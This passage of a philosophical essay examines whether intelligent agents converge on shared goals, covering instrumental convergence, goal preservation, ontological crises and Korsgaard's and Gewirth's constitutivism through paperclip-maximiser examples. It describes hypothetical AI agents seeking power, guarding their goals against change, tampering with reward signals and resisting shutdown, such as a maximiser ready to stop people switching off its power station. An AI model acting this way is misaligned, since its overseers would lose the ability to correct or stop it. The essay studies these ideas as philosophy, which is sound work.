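Tarsney thinks the claim predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute power, which is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position could be better for achieving a goal, and a position that comes close is nearly as good. Most agents would therefore want such power unless getting it meant giving up a great deal or they expected to do well without it. But if future AI agents live among many others of similar strength, as people do now, none of them will have that chance. Seeking power would be risky and would rule out some attractive alternatives, such as a quiet life.

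Agents with different goals seem to tend toward the same means, most strongly when they have few rivals and little to lose. But we can't predict much from this tendency without knowing something about an agent's goals and circumstances.

### Are shared means shared principles?

Suppose the strongest form of the claim were true, and every intelligent agent wanted steel, computers and its own survival. These agents would share the principle of taking the means to their ends. Wanting steel would not be a further principle, because it follows from that one together with a goal and some facts about metallurgy. If someone discovered how to make paperclips out of seawater, a paperclip maximiser would lose interest in steel without changing any of its principles.

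Shared means don't help with the regress of reasons either, because a means never comes at the end of a chain of reasons. The maximiser wants steel to make paperclips and the other agent wants it to make staples, but both final goals are still just as arbitrary. No item on Bostrom's list is inescapable, either. For example, an agent whose only goal is to die as soon as possible has no use for survival, and it can reject survival without relying on it.

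Wanting the same thing can also set agents against each other if they can't all use it at once, which is true of a tonne of steel but not of modus ponens. Tarsney points out that power isn't always scarce. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would give way to any suggestion, each has complete power over the toppings. But if they want different toppings and won't give way, one of them can be sure of getting their choice only if the others can't prevent it. Bostrom similarly concludes that an agent that calculates digits of π may cooperate with people as long as that leads to more digits, and turn against them when it no longer does.

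There have been at least three attempts to get something stronger than shared means out of instrumental convergence.

### When means become ends

The British philosopher Nick Land holds that selection turns means into ends. On his view, agents that last come to want self-preservation, resources and above all intelligence for their own sake, not just as tools for some unrelated purpose. A 2026 essay on LessWrong, *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, restates his argument. It concedes that intelligence doesn't lead to human morality, that a paperclip maximiser is possible, and that no argument would persuade every mind. But it claims that among agents that compete and improve themselves, those whose goals depend directly on greater intelligence have an advantage.

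A paperclip maximiser can value intelligence as a means, but according to the essay, its goal still burdens it in two ways that a rival seeking only to become more capable avoids. It has to keep working out what counts as a paperclip as its understanding of physics changes, and it has to resist any change to itself that would make it more competitive but less devoted to paperclips.

The essay gives no estimate of this disadvantage, but even a small one could matter. Suppose the two kinds of agent start out equally common in a population of fixed size, and paperclip maximisers leave 99 successors for every 100 their rivals leave. The maximisers make up about 27% of the population after a hundred generations, and fewer than one in 20,000 after a thousand.

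Selection takes a long time, and a paperclip maximiser that got far enough ahead early could end the competition. The essay concedes that the dispute depends on this possibility, but argues that a permanent ruler would still need great intelligence to watch for new threats, repair itself and police its own descendants. This is plausible, but the ruler could do all of this just to make paperclips, and with no rivals left, there would be no selection pressure to value intelligence for its own sake.

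It is also doubtful that selection always favours more intelligence. One reader of the essay comments that ants are enormously successful, and suggests that huge numbers of simple agents that copy themselves using few resources and change quickly might outcompete very intelligent ones. The author replies that ants aren't competing with us for control of the universe, and that if they were, we could change their environment faster than they could adapt. Bostrom gives the example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. An agent that wanted intelligence for its own sake would presumably keep its brain, but selection favours intelligence only when its benefits outweigh the resources it uses.

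The essay's evidence that motives expand as intelligence grows comes from human beings, whose ancestors' urge to explore the next valley has led to maps of the cosmic microwave background. But the essay also says that human motives have led to monasteries, fictional characters and people who ruin their lives over chess. The human case is therefore good evidence that goals can drift far from what selection favoured, but much weaker evidence that they drift towards intelligence.

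If Land is right, the surviving agents would share a final goal, which no other argument about shared means could establish. But the goal of "more intelligence" might mean more intelligence in general or more for the agent itself. Two agents that each wanted more for themselves would have goals that sound the same, but they would compete for the same computers.

### Preparing for an unknown goal

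Some critics of the orthogonality thesis argue that an intelligent agent should prepare for any goal it might come to have, since it may acquire its first goal later or its current goal may change. Resources and knowledge would help with almost any goal, so the agent should start collecting them now. On this view, every intelligent agent ends up seeking power, whatever its goal.

The usual reply is that the argument assumes the agent already cares whether its future goals succeed. An agent with no goals doesn't care about that or anything else. Defenders of the argument have asked for proof that such an agent would be indifferent. But their claim covers all intelligent agents, so they must show that none could be indifferent.

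The argument is weaker for an agent that already has a goal. Suppose a paperclip maximiser learns that someone will turn it into a paperclip minimiser tonight and that it can't prevent this. Tomorrow it will use whatever resources it has to destroy paperclips. So it should not collect resources today, and should probably give away or wreck those it has.

The advice is sound for some agents. A household robot that wants to carry out its owner's instructions, but doesn't yet know what they will be, should charge its battery and learn where things are. Like the agent choosing between two doors, it has good reason to keep its options open. But it prepares because it already has the goal of doing what it is told.

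### Defining intelligence by its means

Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher, has proposed that an agent is intelligent to the extent that it tends to obtain the means useful for most goals. She wants a measure that doesn't depend on one fixed goal, unlike Legg and Hutter's, which depends on reward. A paperclip maximiser isn't stupid just because it makes few staples. If a paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser are both good at getting energy from stars, both are intelligent by her definition.

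The definition weakens the orthogonality thesis because, under it, some goals make an agent less intelligent. A very impatient agent grabs what it can at once and never builds up a supply of energy, so it scores badly. An agent that wants to die quickly scores even worse. Taylor also suggests that some goals could be unusually intelligent, in that pursuing them would bring an agent more power than pursuing most other goals.

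But this definition makes it true by stipulation that intelligent agents pursue common means, so it is no longer a discovery about intelligence that they do. The definition also has the odd result that an agent that could solve any problem in mathematics but wanted only to be left alone would count as unintelligent. And to apply it, we need to know which means are useful for most goals and how to weigh them against each other. The choice between the veto and the boost shows that the answers can depend on which goals we expect agents to have.

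Even if we accept the definition, a paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser built the same way could be equally intelligent. As Taylor herself says, they would behave much alike for most of the universe's history, harnessing energy and spreading through space, and would differ in what they manufactured towards the end.

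## Would an agent that reflects on its final goals change them?

A paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser that are both collecting energy could each ask why its product is worth making, as step 1 of the regress argument allows. The argument succeeds only if asking this leads an agent to give up a goal that has no further support, and leads different agents to the same replacement.

### Can almost any goal go with high intelligence?

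Armstrong argues that highly intelligent agents with almost any final goal can exist. He begins with AIXI, an idealised learner that pursues whatever reward its designer specifies, whether for making paperclips or staples. He then imagines an agent with AIXI's impossible powers and the goal of making paperclips, which must design a machine that shares its goal and could exist in our universe. Armstrong expects that the agent would succeed. If so, an efficient paperclip maximiser is physically possible, even if people never work out how to build one.

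Anyone who denies this has to believe that for some goals, every attempt to design an efficient agent with that goal would fail. Armstrong imagines a powerful and truthful being that orders a society to design an efficient agent with some goal G. It promises great rewards for success and threatens destruction for failure, and it will never switch the agent on, so nobody has a moral objection to the work. Someone who denies the claim has to say that the society would fail even with a million years and enormous resources.

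He also imagines an oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. A much simpler machine with goal G could ask the oracle about each of its options and pick the one that best achieves G. Together they would be a superintelligent agent with goal G. So if only certain goals are compatible with superintelligence, nobody can build an oracle, even though any superintelligence must be able to predict the results of its own actions.

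This argument is strong when applied to instrumental intelligence, which is what Armstrong means by "intelligence". He says that "all rational beings would follow the same morality" sounds plausible, but that the same claim about "superefficient algorithms" and their tasks sounds ridiculous. The argument is weaker against the view that only reflective agents converge, because the machine with the oracle might never ask whether G is worth pursuing. A defender of convergence could accept that such a machine could exist and predict that it would drop G if it ever asked.

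Armstrong answers that agents would try to keep their final goals from changing. If a machine with an immoral goal suspected that greater intelligence would make it moral, it would use all its ingenuity to improve itself without that side effect. For the convergence thesis to hold, agents with nearly any goal would have to converge even though they foresaw the change and tried to prevent it. He also asks why unintended changes would make goals more alike, since accidents and bugs would more naturally make them diverge.

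### Judging a new goal by the old one

Agents would resist changing their final goals because they have to judge a new goal by some standard, and the obvious standard is the goal they already have. Häggström asks the reader to imagine a paperclip maximiser that wonders whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It still has its original goal, so it takes "better" to mean "leading to more paperclips". If it estimates that keeping its goal would lead to a trillion paperclips and switching would lead to a million, it keeps its goal. More reflection won't change this, because it will only make the estimates more accurate.

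The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't rise above its narrow view and see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips by some deeper measure. Häggström replied that a machine that did so would never have been a paperclip maximiser. Its goal would have been something like "make paperclips until you find a worthier goal, then pursue that". He later admitted that this reply is somewhat circular, because it assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal of the simpler kind. Armstrong's argument gives some independent support for that assumption, though mainly for agents that don't use any deeper measure.

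*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) shows that whether an agent would change its goal depends on which goal it uses to evaluate the future. Suppose a paperclip maximiser could rewrite itself to give every possible outcome the highest possible score. The paper calls an agent hedonistic if it scores each future moment by the goal it will have at that moment. A hedonistic agent would rewrite itself at once because it would expect perfect scores from then on. An agent that scores the future by its present goal, and understands what rewriting does, would refuse because the rewritten agent would have no reason to make paperclips. The paper also describes an ignorant agent, which uses its present goal but doesn't realise it can change itself, so it might do so by accident.

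Hedonistic agents would come to resemble one another, since each would become satisfied with whatever happened. But this isn't the kind of convergence that the regress argument is meant to establish. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) proves that an idealised agent with unlimited computing resources won't choose to change its utility function if it judges the change by its present goals. Similarly, Gallow finds that even an agent with randomly chosen desires has some bias towards keeping them.

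### When changing a goal serves it

The same reasoning sometimes leads an agent to change its final goal. The paperclip maximiser rewrote its goal to save a mountain of paperclips because it expected the change to leave more paperclips in existence. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) give three conditions that they think cover most such cases: the agent expects that adopting the new goal will serve its old one better, it cares how other agents will treat it, and those agents can at least partly observe its goal.

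In one of their examples, a paperclip maximiser will gain 10 million paperclips if Alice treats it well, and it promises to reward her at a cost of 3 million. Once she has done so, it will do better by breaking the promise and keeping the 3 million. Alice foresees this and treats it badly, so it gets nothing. But suppose the agent first lets Alice see it rewrite its goal so that it no longer cares only about paperclips, and breaking a promise counts as badly as losing 5 million of them. Breaking the promise would now be worth the equivalent of 5 million paperclips to the agent, and keeping it would be worth 7 million. Alice can therefore rely on the reward, so she treats the agent well and it ends up with 7 million paperclips.

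An agent might also make itself hate giving in to blackmail, so that blackmailers leave it alone. If two agents have to agree on how to split $100, one could make itself unwilling to accept less than $80, though if both did this, neither would get anything. A paperclip maximiser that expects to meet enemies who will want to harm it could visibly rewrite itself to detest green paperclips. Its enemies would then make green paperclips to spite it, which would serve its original goal of having more paperclips.

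An agent can end up opposing its original goal through a series of changes that each seemed sensible. Suppose a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser become allies, and each adopts the goal of making both products, with equal weight. A stronger agent that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens war unless they adopt its goal. War would leave 10 units of each product, while obedience would lead to 50 units of thumbtacks and no paperclips. War scores 10 by their shared goal and obedience scores 25, so they obey, and the former paperclip maximiser now wants to destroy paperclips. Miller and colleagues suggest that it should have added a clause to its first revision, forbidding any later change that would be worse by its original goal.

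They treat these cases as exceptions to the orthogonality thesis, because an agent's final goal depends partly on how well it understands bargaining. The exceptions count against the version of the thesis that says almost any goal can go with any level of intelligence in every environment, but not against the version that says each combination is possible in some environment. For example, an agent with no serious rivals could keep wanting paperclips indefinitely.

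At the other extreme, many agents with the same technology compete for barely enough resources to survive. If caring slightly more about being a good ally gets an agent slightly more resources, every survivor may have to give up almost all of its original goal. Miller and colleagues think such agents might converge on nearly the same utility function. Like Land's argument about selection, this argument derives shared goals from competition and doesn't involve the regress of reasons.

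Even extreme competition may not produce a single goal. Suppose agents are either aggressive or passive. An aggressive agent gets 4 units of resources when it meets a passive one, which keeps 1. Two passive agents get 2 each, and two aggressive agents fight and get nothing. If two thirds of the population is aggressive, both types average 4/3 units. Above that share, passive agents do better, and below it, aggressive agents do. So competition would maintain a mixture of two goals, even if every agent were equally intelligent and free to choose.

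### Four ways to keep a bad goal

Müller and Cannon object to a well-known argument for thinking that AI could destroy humanity. As they state it, superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, any level of intelligence can go with any goals, and so superintelligent AI is a threat to human existence. They think the first premise concerns general intelligence and the second concerns instrumental intelligence. An AI capable enough to escape human control would also be capable of ethical reasoning, so it would notice that killing everyone for paperclips is wrong. Häggström quotes the four ways they see to resist this. Someone could hold that intelligent agents:

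1. can't reflect on their goals;
2. can reflect on them but don't;
3. reflect on them but never revise them;
4. revise them but don't act on the revised goals.

Häggström rejects the first because superintelligence by definition includes every cognitive ability that people have. He rejects the fourth because he takes an AI's goal to be whatever it acts to achieve. This is a reasonable convention, but it rules out a machine that sincerely condemns what it is doing, as some smokers condemn their own smoking.

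He partly accepts the second option. A superintelligent agent will constantly review its instrumental goals, but how often it thinks about its final goal may depend on how people design it. People seem to question their lives more than other animals do, but he calls it a wild extrapolation to infer that a superintelligence would do so even more. His main answer is the third option. Apart from cases like those about promises and blackmail, reflection will rarely change a final goal, because the agent judges any replacement by its current goal.

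Müller and Cannon ask why the Go program, if it can work out that killing everyone would improve its chances of winning, couldn't also work out that killing everyone is bad, other things being equal. Häggström answers that the program could certainly consider this idea, but whether it would accept it depends on whether it is true, since greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to believe false claims, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "bad" means "leading to fewer wins at Go", then killing everyone is not bad when the number of wins stays the same.

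If "bad" instead means something that doesn't depend on the agent's goals, such as adding to the world's suffering, the program could discover that killing everyone is bad and still not care. Häggström allows that there might be an objective morality that any sufficiently intelligent agent would discover and feel compelled to follow, though he doubts it. He accepts that most of his reasoning would fail if there were. His reply is convincing if an agent's goals are its only standard, but an agent with general intelligence in Müller and Cannon's sense is supposed to have another.

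### Does the demand lapse with the goal?

In 2025, the philosophers Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler questioned whether even instrumental intelligence requires an agent to keep its goals. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, they distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. The usual argument that an agent should keep its goals relies only on means-rationality. But an agent doesn't violate means-rationality by dropping a goal, because it no longer has the goal when it stops taking the means to it.

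Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight. She paints all day and doesn't press it. On the second day she does nothing about the wall, but by then she no longer wants it to be blue. There seems to be no day on which she has a goal and neglects it.

A critic in an online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* answers that she is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall then and keeping that goal is a necessary means to getting one. In the same discussion, Southan defends a similar character, Ronya, who wants to eat cake whenever someone offers it. She drops this goal on Monday night and refuses cake on Tuesday. Southan says she fails by the goal she used to have, but never fails by a goal while she has it.

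The disagreement seems to depend on what having a goal involves. The would-be tourist who had no ticket could become coherent by giving up on Venice, and if means-end coherence is all that rationality requires, Marian may give up on the wall. But an agent that maximises expected utility does more than avoid such conflicts. It ranks possible futures, and a paperclip maximiser ranks a future with few paperclips low even if nobody in that future will want any, itself included. One participant puts the contrast in symbols. Write V₀ for the agent's present way of valuing states of the world, Vₜ for the way it will value them at time t, and sₜ for the state at t. An agent could maximise either of these:

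- E[Σ V₀(sₜ)], the expected total value of the future by its present goal;
- E[Σ Vₜ(sₜ)], the expected total by whatever goal it has at each time.

An agent of the first kind protects its goal, while one of the second kind, the hedonistic agent described earlier, would adopt goals that are easy to satisfy. Southan claims only that an agent that changed its goals in this way would not be instrumentally irrational. He doesn't claim that agents are of the second kind, or predict that any AI will change its goals. He also finds it plausible that developers will build systems that protect their goals, perhaps because people protect theirs, but he thinks this argument applies to particular machines and not to rational agents in general.

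Even if the objection succeeds, it does little to support the convergence thesis. It allows a paperclip maximiser to stop wanting paperclips, but gives it no reason to stop or to adopt any particular goal afterwards.

### When the world turns out to be different

An agent that learns more about the world may also find that its goal no longer has a clear meaning. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is an agent's model of what the world contains. For example, an agent that knows only classical physics might aim to keep a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If it then learns quantum physics, its best model of the world may not include atoms.

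De Blanc works through a simpler case, in which an agent believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can step left or right and see whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. It wants to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five places.

His method matches each place in the new model to places in the old one, so that the two models agree as closely as possible about what the agent will see and what its steps will do. Each new place then gets the value of the old place it matches. When he ran a program to find the best match, the ends of the new model matched the ends of the old one, and the new middle place matched the two old inner places about equally. The last column below applies the same match to a different agent, whose goal was to stand in the second place from the left.

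| Place in the new corridor | Matching place in the old one | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was the second place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The first agent still wants to stand at the right end, as most people would expect. The second agent used to give every place either full value or none, but it now gives the middle place half the value of its favourite. It acquired this preference only by learning that the corridor was longer, without judging its goal by any deeper standard.

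Even the first agent's goal could be translated another way. In the old corridor, "the right end" and "three steps from the left end" were the same place, but in the new one they are different. De Blanc finds the right end the more natural choice but admits that the place next to it isn't absurd. So two agents could begin with the same goal, make the same discovery, and end up in different places without either being mistaken about the corridor.

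An agent can avoid the problem if its goal refers only to its own sensations or rewards, as AIXI's does, since new theories don't change those. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people who build an agent usually care about its effects on the world, and an agent that cares about a reward signal may tamper with the signal. Sometimes a goal can't be translated into the new theory. Miller and colleagues mention an agent that wants to get as many souls as possible into heaven and then finds out that there is no heaven.

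### Goals that need interpretation

In *Fully Autonomous AI*, Totschnig (2020) argues against the view that a rational agent never changes its final goal. His first argument is that the agent has to interpret what its goal means. A superintelligence told to make as many paperclips as possible, for example, would have to decide whether the objects it makes still count as paperclips once it has used up all the paper, and everyone who might clip it, to make more. If it decides they don't, it will leave most of the world alone.

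He argues that technical definitions don't remove the difficulty, because they depend on scientific theories too. The definition of the metre, for example, refers to light, a vacuum and the second. Someone who today received instructions written in terms of phlogiston, a substance chemists once believed burning things release, would have to decide whether to follow what the writers meant or what they would have meant had they known better.

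This shows that the wording of a goal doesn't fully determine what it means, though for some goals that may not matter much. An agent that wants pieces of bent wire of a certain size would probably keep making much the same things after a revolution in physics, since engineers who learned quantum mechanics still made paperclips the old way. Vaguer goals, such as serving humanity, leave far more to interpretation.

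Totschnig's second argument is about whether the agent would consider its goal valid. He says a general intelligence would understand what goals are, and so would know that a goal is valid only if it serves some higher value. Once it learned where values come from, it would adopt a goal on that basis.

This test is close to the universal demand for reasons and has the same weakness, since a paperclip maximiser could understand it and see no reason to apply it to paperclips. Totschnig expects agents to change their goals whether values come from the objective world, the faculty of reason, evolution or the agent's own will. But agents whose values come from their own wills could choose quite different things, and Totschnig doesn't infer that they would agree with one another or with us. He concludes that people should stop fearing a paperclip maximiser and stop hoping for a superintelligence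 that remains under their control.

Two posts from the Axionic Alignment research project go further. *The Collapse of Fixed Goals* (2025) calls the paperclip maximiser "a cognitively impossible agent". The post argues that to understand the word "paperclip", the agent would have to understand why people asked for paperclips, and would then also understand when the request no longer applied. Because the post treats interpretation as a search for truth, it concludes that the agent couldn't pick whatever meaning suited it, and that harmful goals would disappear as its understanding grew.

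The obvious reply is that an agent can understand a request without caring about the purpose behind it. Many people know that evolution gave them a taste for sugar because sugar was a scarce source of energy. They also know it is no longer scarce, but they still like cake.

The companion post, *Conditionalism & Goal Interpretation* (2025), makes the hopeful conclusion harder to defend. It gives the example of someone who set out to cure cancer in 1950, when people thought cancer was one disease. Researchers have since found hundreds of distinct disorders, so the goal now needs an account of which cures count and how to weigh them. The post argues that agents could disagree about this even if their predictions had fully converged, because a complete theory of what will happen doesn't determine what a goal refers to. That seems right. If so, the search for truth can't by itself lead every agent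 to a harmless interpretation, and the post concludes that any stability has to come from constraints that learning doesn't supply.

Jessica Taylor's obliqueness thesis is a more moderate view. She rejects both the claim that goals converge as intelligence increases and the strong form of orthogonality, on which intelligence and goals vary independently. In her view, greater intelligence can change agents' goals without making them all the same. She thinks a mind doesn't divide neatly into beliefs, which improve with intelligence, and values, which don't change. Some parts of it, such as the concepts it uses to frame its goals, belong to both. The agent in the corridor fits this description, since a change in its beliefs also changed what it valued.

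### Goals that name something still to be discovered

Some goals contain terms that the agent has to investigate. An AI with the goal of maximising humanity's long-term productivity might first conclude that forced labour was the most efficient method. If it then studied what such productivity involves, it might find that people's freedom to direct their own lives is part of it, and reject forced labour as counterproductive. If moral and social terms refer to discoverable facts about psychology or cooperation, agents with such goals might converge as they learned more.

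This is compatible with orthogonality because the AI's final goal hasn't changed. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* makes a similar point in formal terms. Suppose an agent is unsure which of several utility functions is the right one, and revises their probabilities in the light of its history h. It evaluates h by the weighted average

u′(h) = Σ P(u | h) u(h).

Because u′ is a single utility function of the history, an agent that seems to change what it values may have been maximising the same function all along.

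But agents agree after such an inquiry only if they began with the same question and treat the same things as evidence about the answer. Two agents could both want "whatever is truly valuable" and differ in P(u | h), because one treats human approval as evidence of value and the other treats complexity as evidence. More observations won't necessarily make them agree. A paperclip maximiser whose goal specifies the alloy and shape of a paperclip has little to learn about what it wants.

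### A dislike of arbitrary goals

Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, suggested another way reflection might lead to agreement. To improve itself beyond a certain point, an agent may need philosophical ability, meaning the ability to solve confusing problems that it can't easily formalize. The same ability may reliably lead agents to one view about which goal to have. He observed that people are the creatures best able to improve their own decision theories and also the ones that use philosophy to choose their goals. He thought a distaste for arbitrariness was a large part of philosophical reasoning. For example, an ideal philosopher might decide that every goal is arbitrary except seeking pleasure and avoiding pain.

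This is probably the most attractive form of the regress argument, because it requires only that very capable agents tend to dislike having an arbitrary goal, not that such a goal is incoherent. The reply is that an agent that definitely wants paperclips, and knows it, has no motive to act on that dislike. Avoiding arbitrary beliefs helps it make paperclips, since a belief held for no reason is likely to be false and cause mistakes, but avoiding arbitrary goals would lead it to stop making paperclips.

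Wei Dai answered that an agent like this would also be unable to change its decision theory for philosophical reasons, which might limit its power. A causal reasoner that rewrites itself before meeting Newcomb's predictor changes its decision rule only as far as the old rule recommends, whereas a more philosophical agent might see that the old rule was mistaken and replace it completely. If the highest levels of intelligence require such insights, a single-minded paperclip maximiser might never reach them. But its builders could give it a good decision theory from the start, and nobody has shown that agents that improve their methods also tend to change their goals.

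Armstrong put this objection to him by asking why philosophical ability should determine a goal when nobody thinks mathematical ability does. Some systems of axioms are worse than others because they contain contradictions, but it doesn't follow that one system is best. He also thought philosophers have made progress on how to achieve goals better, not on which goals are better. He nevertheless counted the suggestion as weak evidence for convergence.

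It is more plausible that reflection would change the goals of creatures like us. People have many habits, wishes and half-formed ideals, and hardly any of us could state a final goal that explains them all. Someone in this position has no ready answer to the question "What do I really want?", so a dislike of arbitrariness could influence what they decide. Wei Dai wondered whether evolution almost always produces agents of this kind, which could acquire definite goals only through philosophy. Häggström suggests that our flexibility about goals is a symptom of confusion and poor insight into ourselves. Either way, goal preservation gives such agents no reason to resist change, since they have no settled goal to preserve.

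Reflective agents might still settle on different final goals. One person who dislikes arbitrariness may conclude that everyone's pleasure matters equally, because it seems arbitrary to favour their own. Another may conclude that only their own projects matter, because those are the only things they have reason to care about. Each could consider the other's stopping point arbitrary. Häggström, following a suggestion by Armstrong, pictures an agent's final goal as a point that moves through a space of possible goals as the agent reflects. If orthogonality is true, the goal could come to rest almost anywhere. If all reflective agents must come to obey one objective morality, there may be only one resting place. There could also be a few dozen, each attracting the goals that start near it, or none, in which case an agent would keep revising its goal forever.

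## Does being an agent commit one to moral principles?

Reflection could leave different agents with different final goals, unless something about being an agent limits which goals they can end up with. Constitutivists believe there is such a limit. In *Morality, Agency, and Other People*, Walden (2018) describes constitutivism as the view that the conditions of agency give rise to norms with authority over everyone, whatever their ends, projects or station in life.

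The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard explains the idea using house-building. A house with a leaking roof is a bad house, but someone who leaves out the roof and the walls isn't building a house at all. Anyone who builds houses is therefore subject to a standard that comes with the activity. In the same way, anyone who acts would be subject to the standards of action. One plausible standard is taking the means to one's ends. More ambitious constitutivists think that respecting other agents is another. If they are right, some moral principle is inescapable in the sense that step 4 of the regress argument requires, and a paperclip maximiser that fails to respect people is failing at acting, which it can't avoid doing.

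### Korsgaard's regress

In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Korsgaard starts from the ability to step back from a desire and ask whether it is a reason to act. She thinks people answer by appealing to a practical identity, which is a description under which they value themselves. For example, a doctor who wants to stay in bed gets up because her patients are waiting and she cares about being a doctor. The regress runs roughly as follows:

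1. I ask whether one of my desires gives me a reason.
2. The answer depends on some identity that I value.
3. I can question that identity too, and perhaps give it up.
4. But I can't give up every identity, because I would then have no reason to do anything.
5. My need for some identity or other comes from my being a reflective creature that needs reasons to act.
6. So if I treat any identity as a source of reasons, I must value myself as such a creature.

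Korsgaard's example for the third step, quoted in Baiasu's *Constitutivism and Transcendental Practical Philosophy* (2016), is a Capulet who falls in love with a Montague and may decide that being a Capulet doesn't matter. Korsgaard calls what remains at the end "humanity", though an alien could have it. It seems a better place for a chain of reasons to end than a bare wish for paperclips, because every other identity depends on it.

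The last step is doubtful. Baiasu mentions critics who object that it assumes a condition of something's value must itself be valuable. A cure has value only because there is a disease to treat, but nobody values the disease. Baiasu also reads Korsgaard as allowing that people can have the capacity to reflect without valuing it. A paperclip maximiser would value reflection, since thinking badly would lead it to make fewer paperclips. But it would value reflection only as a means, as it values steel, and would replace itself with an unreflective machine that made more paperclips.

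### From one's own humanity to everyone's

To get from agency to morality, Korsgaard has to show that valuing humanity in oneself requires valuing it in others. In 1996 she argued that reasons are public, modeling her argument on Wittgenstein's argument that no language can be private. Suppose you are tormenting a stranger, and he asks how you would like it if someone did that to you. According to Korsgaard, you understand that he is giving you a reason to stop, and you can't hear his words as mere noise.

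Allan Gibbard, in a 1999 discussion of Christine Korsgaard's lectures, doubted that consistency could commit an agent to moral principles. An egoist can understand that a stranger's pain gives the stranger a reason to want it to end, without acquiring a reason of his own to end it. He can consistently apply to everyone the principle that each person's humanity matters to that person. Likewise, a paperclip maximiser could fully understand a staple maximiser and still melt down its staples to make paperclips.

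G. A. Cohen, in a commentary published with the lectures, described a Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour. When the code requires something hideous, the man is reluctant, but he reflects on who he is and concludes that he must do it. He seems to have the kind of obligation Korsgaard describes. She replied that his obligation is in a sense real, but that if he reflected further, he would see that he must give up the role. Her reply depends on the step from valuing his own humanity to valuing other people's, so it won't persuade anyone who agrees with Gibbard. Cohen also pointed out that someone who makes a law for himself can apparently repeal it.

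Korsgaard gave a different argument in *Self-Constitution* (2009), where she holds that to act is to make oneself into a unified agent. Walden reconstructs it like this:

1. To interact with someone, in the strong sense of deliberating together, I must respect their humanity.
2. I must interact with myself, because my present self has to make plans with my future self.
3. I can't restrict my interactions to a particular set of selves, because actions determine what belongs to each self.
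4. So I must respect everyone's humanity.

Walden thinks the third premise is false. Two settlers on a prairie may not yet know exactly where their houses will stand, but one of them can still sensibly decide to work only on her own house. He also rejects the inference, because the circle of people someone deliberates with could have a vague edge and still leave out most of humanity. Similarly, we can't name the exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald, but it doesn't follow that everyone is bald.

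Korsgaard holds that bad actions fail to unify the people who do them. Pauer-Studer (2017), in *Korsgaard's Constitutivism and the Possibility of Bad Action*, objects that villains often plan carefully and may be very well unified. A paperclip maximiser is about as unified as an agent can be. It also meets Kant's demand, which Korsgaard adopts, that an agent be able to will its principle as a universal law, because it would want everyone to make as many paperclips as possible. Pauer-Studer instead treats Kant's principle as constitutive of the practice of morality, as the rules of chess are of chess, and not of agency itself. This explains how agents can act badly. But an agent that rejects the principle then loses only its standing as a moral agent, which a paperclip maximiser would not care about.

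Michael Smith's version of constitutivism appeals directly to arbitrariness. Davis (2016) explains in *Which Moral Requirements Does Constitutivism Support?* that Smith's ideal agent is fully able to know the world and to satisfy its desires. These abilities can conflict. Someone who wants to believe she sings well, whatever the evidence, can satisfy that desire only by damaging her knowledge. Her mind would be more coherent if she also had a stronger desire not to interfere with her own reasoning, so Smith concludes that an ideal agent has this desire about both its present and its future reasoning. The agent also relies on other agents not to interfere, and Smith thinks it would be arbitrary to care about its own reasoning and not theirs. He concludes that agents have a duty to leave other agents' rational capacities alone and a duty to help them have such capacities.

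Davis notes that this move from oneself to others has long been controversial. A paperclip maximiser could distinguish its own reasoning from other agents' on the grounds that its own leads to paperclips and most of theirs doesn't. Extending its concern to others also wouldn't make its mind more coherent, since someone else's confusion is not a conflict among its own desires.

### Gewirth's argument

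Alan Gewirth tried to derive morality from the bare fact that an agent acts for purposes, whatever they are. His argument fills about 380 pages, and an outline by Deryck Beyleveld, who wrote a book defending it, takes 60. Kornai (2014), in *Bounding the impact of AGI*, summarises the main steps, which in simplified form are:

1. I act voluntarily for some purpose.
2. I count that purpose as good.
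3. I need freedom and well-being to act for any purpose.
4. So my freedom and well-being are necessary goods for me.
5. So I have a right to them, which others ought to respect.
6. So every agent has the same right.

In step 2, "good" means only that the agent considers the purpose worth pursuing. The conclusion is what Gewirth calls the Principle of Generic Consistency, which tells each agent to act in accord with other agents' rights to freedom and well-being as well as its own. He holds that any agent who rejects it contradicts itself. (The charge is similar to Apel's performative contradiction.)

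A paperclip maximiser can accept the first three steps. Kornai points out that freedom and well-being are among the means Bostrom expects almost any agent to want, and for a machine well-being might consist of electricity and working parts. Step 4 is less secure. The maximiser needs freedom to act, but paperclips can exist without its acting. If a rival factory would make more paperclips, the maximiser wouldn't count its own destruction as a loss.

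Gewirth defends step 5 by supposing that an agent denies it. The agent would then have to accept that others may take away its freedom. But it also holds that it must have freedom, and Gewirth thinks these attitudes conflict.

Whether being an agent commits one to moral principles depends on what "must" means in the claim that agents must have freedom. A chess player may need her queen to win, but she doesn't think her opponent does wrong by capturing it. An agent's need for freedom is more serious, because a chess player who loses can still pursue other things, whereas an agent without any freedom can't pursue anything at all. But even a need that serious isn't a claim on other people. A maximiser could consistently think that it needs a power station, that people do nothing wrong by switching the station off, and that it will stop them if it can.

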